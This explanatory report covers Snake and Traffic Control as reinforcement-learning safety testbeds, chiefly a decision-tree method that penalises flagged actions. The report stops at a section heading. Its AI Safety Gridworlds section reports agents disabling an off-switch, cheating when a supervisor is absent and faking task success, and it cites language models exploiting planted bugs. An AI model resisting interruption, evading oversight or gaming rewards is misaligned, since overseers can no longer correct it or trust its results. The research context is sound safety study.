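# Snake and Traffic Control as testbeds for safety methods in reinforcement learning

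## What are Snake and Traffic Control, and what counts as undesirable behaviour in them?

Snake and Traffic Control are two small simulated environments where researchers train reinforcement learning agents, which are programs that choose actions, and test ways to make them behave better. In Snake, the agent steers a growing snake around a board and collects apples. In Traffic Control, it sets the lights at a single road junction. Undesirable behaviour is any action the agent's designers do not want, such as one that wastes time, causes damage or exploits a flaw in the scoring.

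The central study is *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023), by Carmel and Katz of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. They used both environments and Aurora, a network congestion controller, to test a method that penalises flagged actions during training. They presented the work at the software engineering conference FSE in July 2024 as *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep-Reinforcement-Learning-Based Software*.

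### One step of Snake

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. In Snake, the agent might start from a state in which the snake is heading up the board, with an apple somewhere above it and nothing in the way. The agent picks an action, such as "up". The environment then moves the snake one cell and returns the next state and a numerical reward, here +1 because the snake came closer to the apple. This cycle repeats until the snake dies, which ends the episode. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that gives an action for each state.

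The agent learns to maximise its total reward over time, not just the reward on its next move. This total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards from now onwards and the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An undated tutorial, *How artificial intelligence plays the "Snake"*, describes an agent with the same moves and rewards as the one in Carmel and Katz, and sets γ to 0.95. An apple worth 10 points then counts for about 6 if it is ten moves away. A death, worth −100, counts for about −60 at the same distance, so it is usually better to give up an apple to stay alive. A death fifty moves away counts for only about −8.

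The tutorial's agent and the traffic agent described below both use Q-learning. For each state s and action a, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted total reward that will follow. After every move, training shifts this estimate towards r + γ max Q(s′, a′), where r is the reward just received and the second term is the discounted value of the best action in the next state s′. If the move earned 1 point, the best estimate in the next state is 12 and γ is 0.95, the target is 1 + 0.95 × 12 = 12.4. The agent first moves entirely at random so that it tries many actions, and the share of random moves then shrinks to 1%. In *deep* reinforcement learning, a neural network with several layers represents the policy or computes these estimates, which lets the agent handle far more states than a table could list.

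### What the Snake agent observes

Carmel and Katz built on a publicly available program, H. Harder's *Snake Played by a Deep Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2022). Their agent receives 12 yes-or-no inputs. Four give the direction of the apple (above, right, below, left), four show whether there is an obstacle directly next to the head on each side, and four give the snake's current heading. If the apple is straight above, no obstacle is next to the head and the snake is heading up, the inputs are 1000 0000 1000. The agent chooses up, right, down or left, but the snake cannot reverse onto itself. The agent gains 10 points for eating an apple, which also lengthens the snake by one, and 1 point for moving towards the apple. It loses 1 point for moving away from the apple and 100 for hitting a wall or the snake's own body.

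Those 12 inputs do not include the distance to the apple, so an apple two cells above the head looks the same as one fifteen cells above. More importantly, they do not include the shape of the snake's body. They show a tail segment only when it is right beside the head, so the snake can move into a pocket formed by its own coils and have no free cell left by the time the inputs show the problem. This seems to limit such agents in practice. The tutorial's snake learned within 50 games to collect 40 to 60 of a possible 399 apples, and the tutorial attributes the shortfall to collisions when the snake loops back on itself. To fix this, it suggests a network that takes in the whole board as an image.

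The agent learned faster with the narrow view than with exact coordinates for the apple and head, and the tutorial suggests the number of states as the reason. In the narrow view, the apple can be left, right or level with the head, and likewise above, below or level. There are also 16 patterns of adjacent obstacles and 4 headings. That makes at most 3² × 2⁴ × 4 = 576 states, few enough for a plain table to hold the entire policy. Replacing the apple's direction with both sets of coordinates on a 20-by-20 board raises the count to 20⁴ × 2⁴ × 4, or just over ten million (the tutorial prints a figure ten times too small).

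### Traffic Control

The second environment is one junction where four roads meet. Carmel and Katz count eight lanes, one for going straight and one for turning left from each direction. They divide each lane into ten segments, and the agent receives one yes-or-no input per segment, 80 in all, which tells it whether there are cars there. At each step it picks one of four green-light configurations:

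- north and south, straight on
- north and south, turning left
- east and west, straight on
- east and west, turning left

The environment comes from code that Andrea Vidali of the University of Milano-Bicocca extracted from a master's thesis and made public in 2019. According to Vidali's description in *Deep Q-Learning Agent for Traffic Signal Control*, each arm of the junction is 750 metres long and has four incoming lanes, sixteen in total. The left-turn lane has its own ten cells, while the other three lanes share ten between them, so a "lane" in Carmel and Katz is sometimes a group of three. Each input is on when its cell contains at least one vehicle. A green phase lasts 10 seconds, and a change of configuration triggers 4 seconds of yellow. Unlike Snake, this environment needs a neural network, because 80 yes-or-no inputs allow 2⁸⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴. Vidali's network has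 five hidden layers of 400 units each.

The reward for each step is the drop in total waiting time, W, since the previous decision. W is the total time that cars still approaching the junction have spent at zero speed. Suppose ten cars have each stood for 30 seconds on the northern approach and every other lane is empty, so W is 300. If the agent keeps the light green for the empty east–west lanes for another ten seconds, W rises to 400 and the reward is −100. If it switches to north–south and all ten cars get through the junction, W drops to zero and the reward is +300.

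It may look odd to reward a *change* in waiting time instead of low waiting time as such, but a little algebra shows that the two are closely related. With discounting, the rewards over a long run add up to

W₀ − (1 − γ)(W₁ + γW₂ + γ²W₃ + …)

where W₀ is the waiting time at the start and W₁, W₂ and so on are its values after each later decision. The agent cannot affect W₀. So the only way to raise the total is to keep W low at the steps that follow, with the nearest steps counting most.

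The cars come from SUMO (Simulation of Urban MObility), an open-source traffic simulator from the German Aerospace Center. SUMO is "microscopic", meaning that it models each vehicle individually, with its own route, instead of treating traffic as a flow. Its runs are deterministic unless the user adds randomness, which Vidali does. Every episode has 1,000 cars with newly drawn arrival times, so the agent cannot succeed by memorising one sequence of arrivals. Arrivals build up quickly towards the middle of the episode and then tail off slowly. Three quarters of the cars go straight on and the rest turn.

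In this report, Traffic Control with capital letters always means the junction with lights. Some papers on reward hacking use "traffic control" for a different task, in which the agent drives autonomous cars that merge onto a highway without signals. SUMO can be used for both kinds of work, since its listed applications include training traffic-light plans and studying the effects of autonomous vehicles on traffic.

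### The two behaviours that Carmel and Katz flagged

In Snake, Carmel and Katz noticed that a snake already moving towards the apple sometimes turned in another direction although no obstacle was nearby. In the example above, with inputs 1000 0000 1000, the action "left" would be a clear case. The agent has no information about coils of its body further ahead, so it cannot be turning on purpose to avoid them, even if a few of these turns might look like such detours to someone watching the whole board. The case is less clear when the apple lies diagonally, because a snake heading up towards an apple above and to the right also gets closer by turning right. The paper describes the behaviour as a sudden switch to another direction, which does not clearly exclude that harmless turn.

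In Traffic Control, the flagged behaviour is giving the green light to empty lanes while others are jammed. A lane counts as jammed when cars occupy the two segments closest to the junction. One car is enough to switch on a segment's input, so two cars, one in each segment, give the agent the same signals as a solid queue over the same stretch. A flagged decision may therefore have held up anything from two drivers to a long line of traffic.

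### Inefficiency, danger and exploiting the reward

Undesirable behaviour includes at least three different problems, and a method that addresses one may not address the others. An action can be inefficient, wasting time or opportunity without doing damage. It can be dangerous, leading to a crash or other harm. Or it can exploit a faulty reward, earning the agent points in a way its designers never intended.

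Both flagged behaviours are inefficiencies. The snake takes longer to reach its apple, and the drivers sit at a red light for no reason. Danger in Snake means running into a wall or the snake's own body, which carries a separate penalty of 100 points. In Traffic Control the agent can hardly cause any danger, because none of the four configurations gives green to crossing streams of traffic, and the yellow phase comes on automatically. Designers of signal controllers often restrict the agent's choices in this way to prevent danger. Alsaqabi (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning–Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections*, simulated a real junction in Kuwait with SUMO and let the agent set only the length of each green phase, between 15 and 60 seconds. The order of the phases and the 3-second yellow stayed fixed for safety. Inefficiency can still lead to danger, since a driver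 stuck at a red light for long enough might run it, but Alsaqabi's simulation assumes that every driver obeys the signals.

A Snake agent can exploit a badly designed reward. In the standard version, a step towards the apple earns +1 and a step away earns −1. Going round in circles therefore earns nothing (ignoring the discount), because any closed loop has as many steps towards the apple as away from it. The tutorial describes a version in which the −1 was changed to +1, so every step earned a point as long as the snake stayed alive. The agent learned to walk in circles, and it avoided death very well but no longer really played the game.

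The *proxy reward* is the score that training maximises, and the *true reward* is a score for what the designers want. Some papers call these the observed reward and the hidden reward, and the true reward is also called the "performance function". In Snake, a reasonable true reward would be the number of apples eaten before death. The points for moving closer to or further from an apple belong to the proxy reward, because they are there only to help the agent learn. Adding such points is known as reward shaping.

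In traffic control, the gap between the goal and the reward is easier to overlook. Carmel and Katz describe the agent's goal as maximising the junction's throughput, whereas Vidali's code rewards reductions in the time that cars spend at a standstill. The two usually go together, but not always, since a car creeping forward at walking pace adds nothing to the waiting time. Alsaqabi chose another proxy for much the same purpose, a weighted sum that rises with the number of cars that get through and falls with queue length and waiting time. All of these measures only approximate what a city wants from its traffic lights.

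Reward hacking means scoring well on the proxy reward while doing badly on the true one. The circling snake is an example, because it collects a point per step and eats few apples or none. The behaviours that Carmel and Katz flagged are not reward hacking, because they lose points on the proxy too. A snake that turns away from an apple straight ahead gets −1 when it could have had +1, and a traffic agent that keeps a queue waiting at a red light loses reward for every extra second. Carmel and Katz trace much undesirable behaviour to reward functions that capture general trends but miss particular cases, but they also describe the flagged traffic decisions as counterproductive to the agent's own goals. For these two behaviours, at least, the reward already favoured the right action, so the likelier cause is that the agents had not fully learned to maximise it.

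## Why study undesirable behaviour in such simple environments?

Bad decisions harm nobody in a simulation. No real drivers are delayed by a needless red light in Traffic Control, and a snake that hits a wall starts again. This matters most during training, because a reinforcement learning agent learns what to avoid partly by doing it. *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang et al., 2022) lists harms that mistakes could cause outside a simulator: robots could hurt the people around them, and recommender systems could spread false or racially discriminatory information. It also notes that most applications of reinforcement learning were still simulations.

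A simulation also lets researchers define the true reward explicitly and measure it. The program can record how many apples the snake has eaten and how long each car has waited. In a deployed system, the designers may have only an informal idea of the true reward, so nobody can calculate how far the proxy reward departs from it, and an agent that exploits the proxy would appear to succeed.

Experiments in small environments are quick to repeat. Two training runs of the same method can end very differently, because the network starts with random weights and the agent makes random moves. Researchers therefore repeat the training with several *seeds*, the numbers that determine these random draws. In *Revisiting Rainbow*, Obando-Ceron and Castro (2020) calculated how long this takes in larger environments. Training one agent on one Atari video game took about five days on a specialised processor,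 so 57 games with five seeds each came to 1,425 days of computing. On four small control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, even the slowest run took less than two hours on an ordinary processor, so Obando-Ceron and Castro could use 100 seeds per task.

Researchers can also change one factor and keep the rest constant. They can send the same 1,000 cars, at the same moments, to two traffic agents, which is impossible on a real street. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) recommends separate seeds for the agent and the environment for this reason. If both agents face the same sequence of events, much of the luck cancels out when researchers compare their scores, so they need fewer runs to detect a difference.

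Finally, a person can watch a short run and see what went wrong, as Carmel and Katz did when they noticed needless turns in Snake that the total score would not have shown.

These reasons still apply to much more capable systems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) returned to small grid environments because most known cases of reward hacking had been discovered after the fact, in large proprietary models that outsiders cannot practically retrain.

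### AI Safety Gridworlds

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) states this approach most clearly. It introduces nine environments, each a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells in which the agent moves left, right, up or down. Episodes last at most 100 steps. In most of the environments the agent loses 1 point per step, and in several it earns 50 for reaching a goal. The team kept the grids simple so that agents could learn easily and few other factors could explain the results. They also saw the grids as a minimal safety check, since an algorithm that behaves unsafely even there is unlikely to behave safely in a more complex setting.

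In each environment, the agent trains on a proxy reward, and the researchers judge it by a true reward that it never sees. If the two differ, Leike and colleagues call the task a *specification problem*, because the training reward leaves out something the designers want. If they are the same, it is a *robustness problem*, in which something other than the reward makes it hard to do well, such as a change in the environment after training.

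The absent supervisor environment is a specification problem. A short path to the goal crosses a forbidden tile, and the agent loses 30 points for crossing it only if a supervisor is present. The true reward subtracts the 30 points in both cases. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reuses this environment and gives the totals. With no supervisor, the short path earns 47 points in training and the long path earns 41, so training favours the short path. Under the true reward, the short path earns 17 and the long path still earns 41.

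The incentive can be much stronger. In the off-switch environment, the direct route takes 8 steps and earns 42 points, but it passes a tile with a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends. A frozen agent finishes with −100, so the direct route earns (42 − 100)/2 = −29 on average. A detour of 4 extra steps, which lets the agent press a button that disables the freezing, always earns 38. The designers want an agent that lets people interrupt it, so their true reward counts only the episodes without an interruption, in which the direct route earns 42 and the detour earns 38.

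Leike and colleagues trained two agents that were recent at the time, Rainbow and A2C, each for a million steps per environment. Rainbow is a deep Q-learning agent with several improvements, while A2C adjusts its policy directly.

| Environment | Type | What the designers wanted | What the agents did in 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-switch | Specification | Accept the risk of interruption | A2C pressed the button; Rainbow took the direct route |
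| Side effects | Specification | Push a box only where it can be moved back | Both pushed it where it was stuck |
| Absent supervisor | Specification | Avoid the forbidden tile at all times | Both crossed it when the supervisor was absent |
| Boat race | Specification | Sail round the track | Both moved back and forth |
| Tomato watering | Specification | Water the plants | Both put a bucket over their head, which made all the plants look watered |
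| Whisky and gold | Robustness | Walk around a drink that makes later moves mostly random | Rainbow drank it; A2C did not take part |
| Lava world | Robustness | Reach the goal after the lava has shifted | Both failed, with average scores of −72.5 (Rainbow) and −78.5 (A2C) |
| Friend or foe | Robustness | Find the reward whether a friend, a foe or chance has placed it | A2C did almost perfectly; Rainbow eventually did badly against the foe |
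| Island navigation | Robustness | Reach the goal without ever touching water | Both learned the route but entered the water more than 100 times |

These results are now mainly of historical interest. Neither agent had any mechanism for dealing with a faulty reward, so the team expected them to fail on the specification problems. The team ran 20 seeds per environment and dropped the worst quarter because A2C's training was sometimes unstable. Patterson and colleagues count discarding runs among the common errors in the field, since a failed run is part of how an algorithm performs. The averages therefore overstate how reliably these agents learn, but the finding that agents with high training scores did badly on the true reward still holds.

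The friend-or-foe environment is simple enough to reveal why the Rainbow agent's score declined, which the score alone would not show. The foe predicts which of two boxes the agent will open and puts the reward in the other, so the agent has to be unpredictable. Rainbow learned to push upwards against a wall and wait for a random exploratory move to carry it left or right. This worked quite well at first, but the share of random moves shrinks to 1% during training, and by then the agent spent most of its time against the wall.

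Leike and colleagues argue that specification problems deserve priority. Training encourages robustness because a more robust agent earns more reward, but a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. By that standard, the two behaviours Carmel and Katz flagged are among the easier problems, since better training might remove them without changing the reward.

### The boat race, step by step

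The boat race is simple enough to work out by hand. In DeepMind's published code, *ai_safety_gridworlds*, the track is a ring of eight cells around a central wall. The four corner cells are plain, and each of the four cells between them has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent loses 1 point for every step and gains 3 for entering an arrow cell in the direction of its arrow. The true reward is +1 for each clockwise step and −1 for each counterclockwise step.

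An agent that sails round the track enters four arrow cells per lap. An agent can also move back and forth between an arrow cell and the corner before it.

| Behaviour | Steps per cycle | Training reward per cycle | Training reward per step | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completing laps | 8 | 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Moving back and forth over one arrow | 2 | 3 − 2 = 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

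Over an episode of 100 steps, both behaviours earn 50 points in training. On the true reward, the racing agent scores 100 for completing twelve and a half laps, and the other agent scores 0. For sailing clockwise, Gallego reports 10 points on the training reward and 20 on the true reward, which matches these rates over 20 steps.

The two behaviours therefore earn exactly the same training reward, even with discounting, because both produce the same sequence of rewards: +2, −1, +2, −1 and so on. The most likely reason both agents in 2017 ended up going back and forth is that this loop is easier to learn, since the agent needs the right action in only two cells instead of eight.

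The boat race gridworld differs from the game that inspired it, CoastRunners, in which players race boats and score by hitting targets along the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire and crashing into other boats, yet it scored 20% higher on average than human players, and higher than any agent could by finishing the course normally. The reward in CoastRunners therefore favoured the exploit, while the reward in the gridworld only fails to discourage it. A bonus of one point per lap would break the tie in the gridworld, but a bonus in CoastRunners would have to outweigh the lagoon's whole advantage, so a remedy that works in the gridworld could easily fail in the original game.

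A better fix might be to deduct 3 points whenever the agent backs off an arrow. By the same calculation, going back and forth would then earn −1 per step, and laps would still earn 0.5.

### Four claims that a toy result might support

One clear case is enough to show that a failure can occur. The claim carries over to another system only if that system also has a score that can rise without progress towards the goal, and an agent able to find out how. In the boat race, simple arithmetic shows that the exploit yields as much reward as racing, and the experiment shows that ordinary training leads agents to it. An agent that passes all nine tests may still fail elsewhere, and Leike and colleagues themselves stress that tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that none exists.

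To support a claim about why an undesirable behaviour occurs, researchers have to change the suspected cause and leave everything else alone. In the whisky and gold environment, for example, the drink earns the agent 5 points but makes 90% of its later moves random, so it takes much longer to reach the gold. Q-learning updates its estimates with the value of the *best* next action, as if the agent could still walk straight to the gold after drinking. A related rule called Sarsa uses the action the agent actually takes next, so its estimates include the effect of the random moves. When the team replaced Q-learning with Sarsa in the Rainbow agent, it learned to avoid the drink.

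This explanation should hold wherever an agent learns by Q-learning and chance often overrides its choices, but the cause must also be strong enough in the new setting to matter. The Snake agent in the tutorial also uses Q-learning, but only 1% of its moves are random by the end of training, so the difference between the two rules should be small.

Showing that one method works better than another takes far more evidence than most papers offer. In *Position*, Jordan, White and colleagues (2024) ran eight algorithms on fourteen classic environments, about 334,000 times for each combination of algorithm and environment. They then drew small samples from these runs, treated each as a typical study, and checked how often its 95% confidence intervals missed the right answer. When all environments counted equally, the intervals became reliable only with more than 100 seeds per combination. Highly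 cited papers often used one, three or five seeds.

Careful tuning matters as well. Patterson and colleagues repeated a well-known comparison between two algorithms, SAC and DDPG, on a simulated running robot. With 30 seeds instead of the original 5, SAC's results were lower and more variable than the published ones. An undocumented phase of random moves at the start of training accounted for much of the gap, and picking the best 5 of the 30 seeds narrowed it further. When neither algorithm had that phase, properly tuned DDPG was competitive with SAC and probably better.

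Even a reliable ranking of methods has to hold in several environments before anyone can expect it to hold in another. Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements, was developed on Atari games, and Obando-Ceron and Castro tested whether small tasks would have led to the same conclusions. The results broadly agreed, and the agent with all the improvements was the best overall. But one improvement, predicting the whole range of possible future rewards instead of the average, sometimes made results worse on the small tasks, although it had helped on Atari. This suggests that a method for reducing undesirable behaviour may keep a large overall advantage in a new environment even if one of its components stops helping.

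The hardest claim to support with a small environment is how large an effect will be elsewhere, because the designers choose many of the numbers that determine that size. In the absent supervisor environment, the short path's true reward is 30 points below its training reward because the designers set the penalty at 30. With a penalty of 60, the same path would have a true reward of −13 instead of 17, even though the agent's behaviour was unchanged. Similarly, a method's success in halving needless turns in Snake depends on how often that particular agent made them before. To predict the size of an effect in a real system, researchers would need a testbed where tempting situations arise about as often as they do in that system and offer similar rewards.

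Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) show in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* that such figures can vary widely between exploits, even within the same set of games. They planted detectable exploits in text games for language models. GPT-5.4-mini never opened a hidden file containing the answer, but it exploited a planted software bug in 40% of its runs.

### Objections to simple testbeds

Building an expected failure into an environment is only a minor fault when the aim is to explain that failure. The boat race's designers, for example, already knew about CoastRunners and made a small copy of it. Patterson and colleagues recommend *diagnostic environments*, which isolate a problem or exaggerate it until it can be measured, and they advise starting with one where the researcher is confident of the outcome. Such environments can still produce surprising results. Baird's counterexample, an environment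 with seven states, was designed to make a standard learning method break down. Researchers later found that some common modifications seem to prevent the breakdown, although no theory suggests that they should. However, researchers cannot use an environment that exaggerates a problem to measure how common the problem is.

Snake and Traffic Control are less open to this objection. Carmel and Katz took both environments from other people's code and found the flagged behaviours in agents trained in them in the usual way. *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation* (2026), a study of agents trained on formal task descriptions, defends its results on the same grounds, since it used published environments whose rewards nobody had adjusted to produce them.

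A second worry is that researchers tune their methods to the testbed. Patterson and colleagues describe how someone might keep adding components to an algorithm until it improves on the video game Pong, and learn little that is useful anywhere else. Researchers can also change the environment to suit the algorithm. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, one popular version ends each episode after 200 steps. This helped agents with neural networks but changed the task. The usual safeguard is to test a finished method on a task not used to develop it, though one such task is weak evidence. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026), which used an automated search to design rewards for small grid tasks, acknowledges that its claim of transfer rests on a single held-out task. Snake and Traffic Control are different enough that success in both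 is better evidence that a method generalises than success in two versions of Snake, provided that researchers do not redesign the method for each.

The most serious objection is that a small environment may leave out whatever causes failures in practice. Researchers discuss this as a question of *validity*, which has several parts. The flagged behaviours in Snake and Traffic Control have fairly good *construct validity* as measures of inefficiency, meaning that they measure what they are supposed to. Their *content validity*, or coverage of the whole subject, is weaker if the subject is undesirable behaviour in general, which also includes danger and reward hacking. The findings may also lack *external validity*, meaning that they may not hold outside the test, because a simulated junction has no broken sensors or drivers who ignore the lights.

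Many larger benchmarks have similar weaknesses. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks by Bean and colleagues, found that definitions of what was being measured were often missing or disputed. According to the summary in *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), only 16% of the benchmark papers used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless or misleading, while *EvalSafetyGap* cautions that a difference reported without statistics is not necessarily noise. The milder view seems right for simple testbeds, because a missing confidence interval undermines a ranking of methods far more than a demonstration that a failure can occur. In reinforcement learning, *Can we hop in general?* (2024), a discussion of a popular simulated hopping task, similarly argues that researchers have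 yet to establish what their benchmarks represent.

More realistic environments would help, but for some behaviours they may be unsafe. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated 19 studies of risky behaviour in AI systems available up to mid-2025, and none achieved high external validity. They suggest that no responsible experiment may be able to achieve it for the most dangerous behaviours, because a realistic test could itself do harm. Where the behaviour is less dangerous, researchers can make the environment richer and still repeat experiments easily. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020) uses a complex dungeon game that needs little computing power, and Leike and colleagues planned to follow their grids with more varied environments, including three-dimensional worlds with physics.

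## How can examples of bad decisions be turned into a training penalty?

A person watching Snake can see that a turn away from the apple was a bad move. To discourage such moves in training, researchers need a test that a program can apply to every move automatically. Carmel and Katz build this test from examples, in six steps:

1. Record what an existing agent does as a list of state-action pairs. Each pair holds a situation the agent observed and the action it took there.
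2. Label every pair as desirable or undesirable.
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts the label from the pair.
4. Read the tree to understand the behaviour, and correct it if necessary.
5. Train the agent again, and worsen its reward whenever the tree flags a pair as undesirable.
6. Repeat the training with several sizes of penalty and choose among the resulting agents.

The tree is used only during training, so the finished agent can still take a flagged action, whereas a shield would block that action.

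### Labels and decision trees

For Snake, Carmel and Katz used about 3,500 undesirable and 18,000 desirable pairs. For Traffic Control they used about 14,000 undesirable and 82,000 desirable pairs, and for Aurora about 11,000 of each. They recorded the Snake and Aurora pairs while the original agents were still training, which probably helped because a partly trained agent makes a wider range of mistakes than a fully trained one.

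A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no tests. Each answer leads to another test or to a final label, so classifying a new pair means following the answers from the top of the tree to a label. A learning program chooses each test by trying many candidates and keeping the one that best separates the labels.

Suppose there are 100 labelled Snake pairs, 20 of them undesirable. Gini impurity, a common measure of how mixed a group is, gives the chance that two random draws from the group have different labels. For these pairs it is 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32. The test "did the snake go straight on?" might put 60 pairs in the "yes" group, all desirable, and 40 in the "no" group, half of them undesirable. The groups' impurities are 0 and 0.5, which average 0.2 when weighted by group size. The test "is there an obstacle on the left?" might produce two groups of 50 with 10 undesirable pairs in each, which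 leaves the impurity at 0.32. The program therefore picks the first test, then repeats the search within each mixed group.

### The grammar

The program can only choose from the tests it is given, and the raw inputs make poor tests. Testing whether the apple is above the snake does little to help judge a move unless the tree also takes into account where the snake was heading. Carmel and Katz therefore write a *grammar* for each environment, a set of rules that combine the raw inputs into more useful features.

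In Snake, the grammar can compare the heading with the apple's direction. Carmel and Katz add the chosen action to the 12 inputs, which gives four groups (apple, obstacles, heading and action), each with one entry for up, right, down and left. The IsEqual feature checks whether two groups have the same value for a given direction. For "up", the heading and apple groups match if the snake is heading up and the apple is above it, or if neither is true, so a single match does not prove that the snake is moving towards the apple.

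In Traffic Control, the grammar can average the inputs for the segments of a lane nearest the junction. Each input is 0 or 1, so the average over the two nearest segments is 0 if both are empty, 0.5 if one has cars and 1 if both do. An average of 1 matches the definition of a jammed lane that Carmel and Katz used for their labels.

A suitable grammar makes the tree shorter. The Traffic Control tree had 10 levels and a balanced accuracy above 99%. With the Snake grammar, it needed 20 levels to reach 98% and was harder to read. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on desirable and undesirable pairs. It is the better measure here because a tree that labeled every Snake pair desirable would be right 84% of the time but have a balanced accuracy of only 50%.

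### Reading the tree

The full Snake tree has 8 levels and a balanced accuracy of 99.92%, but the top three levels alone reach 94.8%. One branch in those levels labels a pair desirable if the heading and action entries match for down, right and up. Exactly one heading entry and one action entry are switched on, so the entries for left must match too, and the branch therefore labels going straight on as desirable.

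Another branch covers pairs in which either the heading or the action is "down", but not both, and the snake is heading down only if the apple is below it. Carmel and Katz found these pairs mostly undesirable. Either the snake is heading down towards an apple below it and turns aside, or it is heading left or right and turns down although the apple is not below it. The second move always takes the snake further from the apple, but the snake may not have been approaching the apple before it turned, which could explain why they did not find all of these pairs undesirable.

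Obstacles matter only at the deeper levels of the tree, presumably because the snake rarely has one nearby. Keeping only the top three levels to make the tree easier to read might therefore penalise necessary swerves as well as needless turns.

People can check only a small tree in full. Carmel and Katz found inspection easier at a depth of about 5, and *Interpretable machine learning methods for predictions in systems biology from omics data*, a review from another field, also links readability to depth. The Traffic Control tree had 511 nodes and 256 separate branches, and Carmel and Katz began with its top three levels. But the penalty depends on the whole tree, including branches nobody has read. The method includes correcting the tree, but Carmel and Katz report no corrections in their three case studies.

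### The reward rule

During retraining, the tree checks each pair, and the program changes the reward r only if the tree flags it. The size of the change depends on the reward modifier α, a number between 0 and 1:

- if r is zero or positive, the new reward is r × α
- if r is negative, the new reward is r ÷ α

With a modifier of 0.1, a reward of +1 for a flagged action becomes 0.1 and a reward of −1 becomes −10. A reward of 0 stays 0, so the agent receives no penalty for that action. Every move in Snake has a nonzero reward, so this can only happen in Traffic Control. The reward there is the change in total waiting time, which can be zero when cars that clear the junction during the yellow phase offset the extra waiting elsewhere.

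The earlier sections suggested that the snake's needless turns were a failure to learn, since the reward already favoured going straight. The Q-learning update shows why a penalty could still help. In the earlier example of that update, a move that earned 1 point was worth 12.4. If that move is going straight, and turning away leads to an equally good state, turning away is worth 10.4. A network whose estimates are off by a few points could easily rank turning away higher. With a modifier of 0.1, turning away loses another 9 points and is worth 1.4. The gap grows from 2 points to 11, so errors of a few points would no longer reverse the ranking.

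The rule lowers negative rewards much more than positive ones. A flagged +1 falls to 0.1, while a flagged −1 falls to −10. This is useful in Snake if the tree wrongly flags a harmless turn towards a diagonal apple, because the turn's +1 reward stays slightly positive. In Traffic Control, the penalty also grows with the delay. Flagging a decision to hold two stationary cars for ten seconds might change its reward from −20 to −200, and with ten cars the reward might change from −100 to −1,000.

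But the rule also depends on where zero lies on the reward scale. If a designer added 2 points to every reward in Snake, turning away from the apple would earn +1 instead of −1, and the same modifier would subtract 0.9 points instead of 9. Carmel and Katz call their choice of rule "quite arbitrary" and say other rules could replace it.

The paper's printed pseudocode leaves some doubt about which action is penalized. It calculates the reward for the previous action but applies the tree to the action the agent has just chosen. If the working program does the same, it penalizes the action before the bad one.

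Carmel and Katz propose choosing the modifier by training several agents with different values and keeping the one with the best reward. Taken literally, this method could select the original agent wherever the penalty reduces performance, as it did slightly in Snake. A designer who cares about the flagged behaviour would also need to consider how often it occurs.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

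Adding rewards to guide an agent can easily backfire. *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides (Klassen, 2016), gives an example with a row of four positions leading to a goal worth 100 points. Each step costs 1 point. To encourage progress, the designer adds 3 points for every step forward. A step forward then earns 2 points and a step back costs 1, so going back and forth earns 1 point per round trip. Without discounting, an agent that does this for long enough collects more than the goal is worth.

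Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a way to avoid this. The designer first gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might express how close the state is to the goal. For a move from s to s′, the extra reward is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. In Klassen's example, the potential rises by 3 with each position. A step forward still gains 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3, so a round trip costs 2 points, just as it did before the designer added anything.

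The same cancellation happens on any route. The extra rewards over a long run add up to

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Every term cancels except −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. The extra rewards therefore change every policy's total from that state by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all rewards by the same positive number, no other change preserves the best policy in every environment.

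Carmel and Katz multiply only the flagged rewards, so their rule has no such guarantee. Suppose two actions lead to the same next state. The first earns 10 points and is flagged by the tree, while the second earns 4 and is not flagged. With a modifier of 0.5, the first action still earns 5 points and remains the better choice. With a modifier of 0.1, it earns only 1 point, so the second is better. The best action changes only when the modifier falls below 0.4, so a small penalty may have no effect on the best policy.

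A penalty may be meant to change the best policy. In *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Yerushalmi, Amir and colleagues, including Katz, wanted to stop Aurora from repeatedly raising its sending rate at the expense of other users of the same link. Aurora's reward did not include fairness to those users, so a method that preserved the best policy could not have added it. The team instead gave the agent a fixed reward of −4.5 whenever it raised the rate for a third time in a row. Penalties of less than 2 points failed to change the behaviour, and penalties of 10 or more disrupted learning of the main task. A fixed penalty also avoids the gap at zero in Carmel and Katz's rule.

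Carmel and Katz suggest that their method could use potential-based shaping instead. Ng and colleagues' result implies that this could help the agent find the policy that the reward already favours, but could not make it prefer a different one. Shaping might therefore be enough to prevent needless turns in Snake, but it would not prevent behaviour that the reward favours, such as an exploit.

### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

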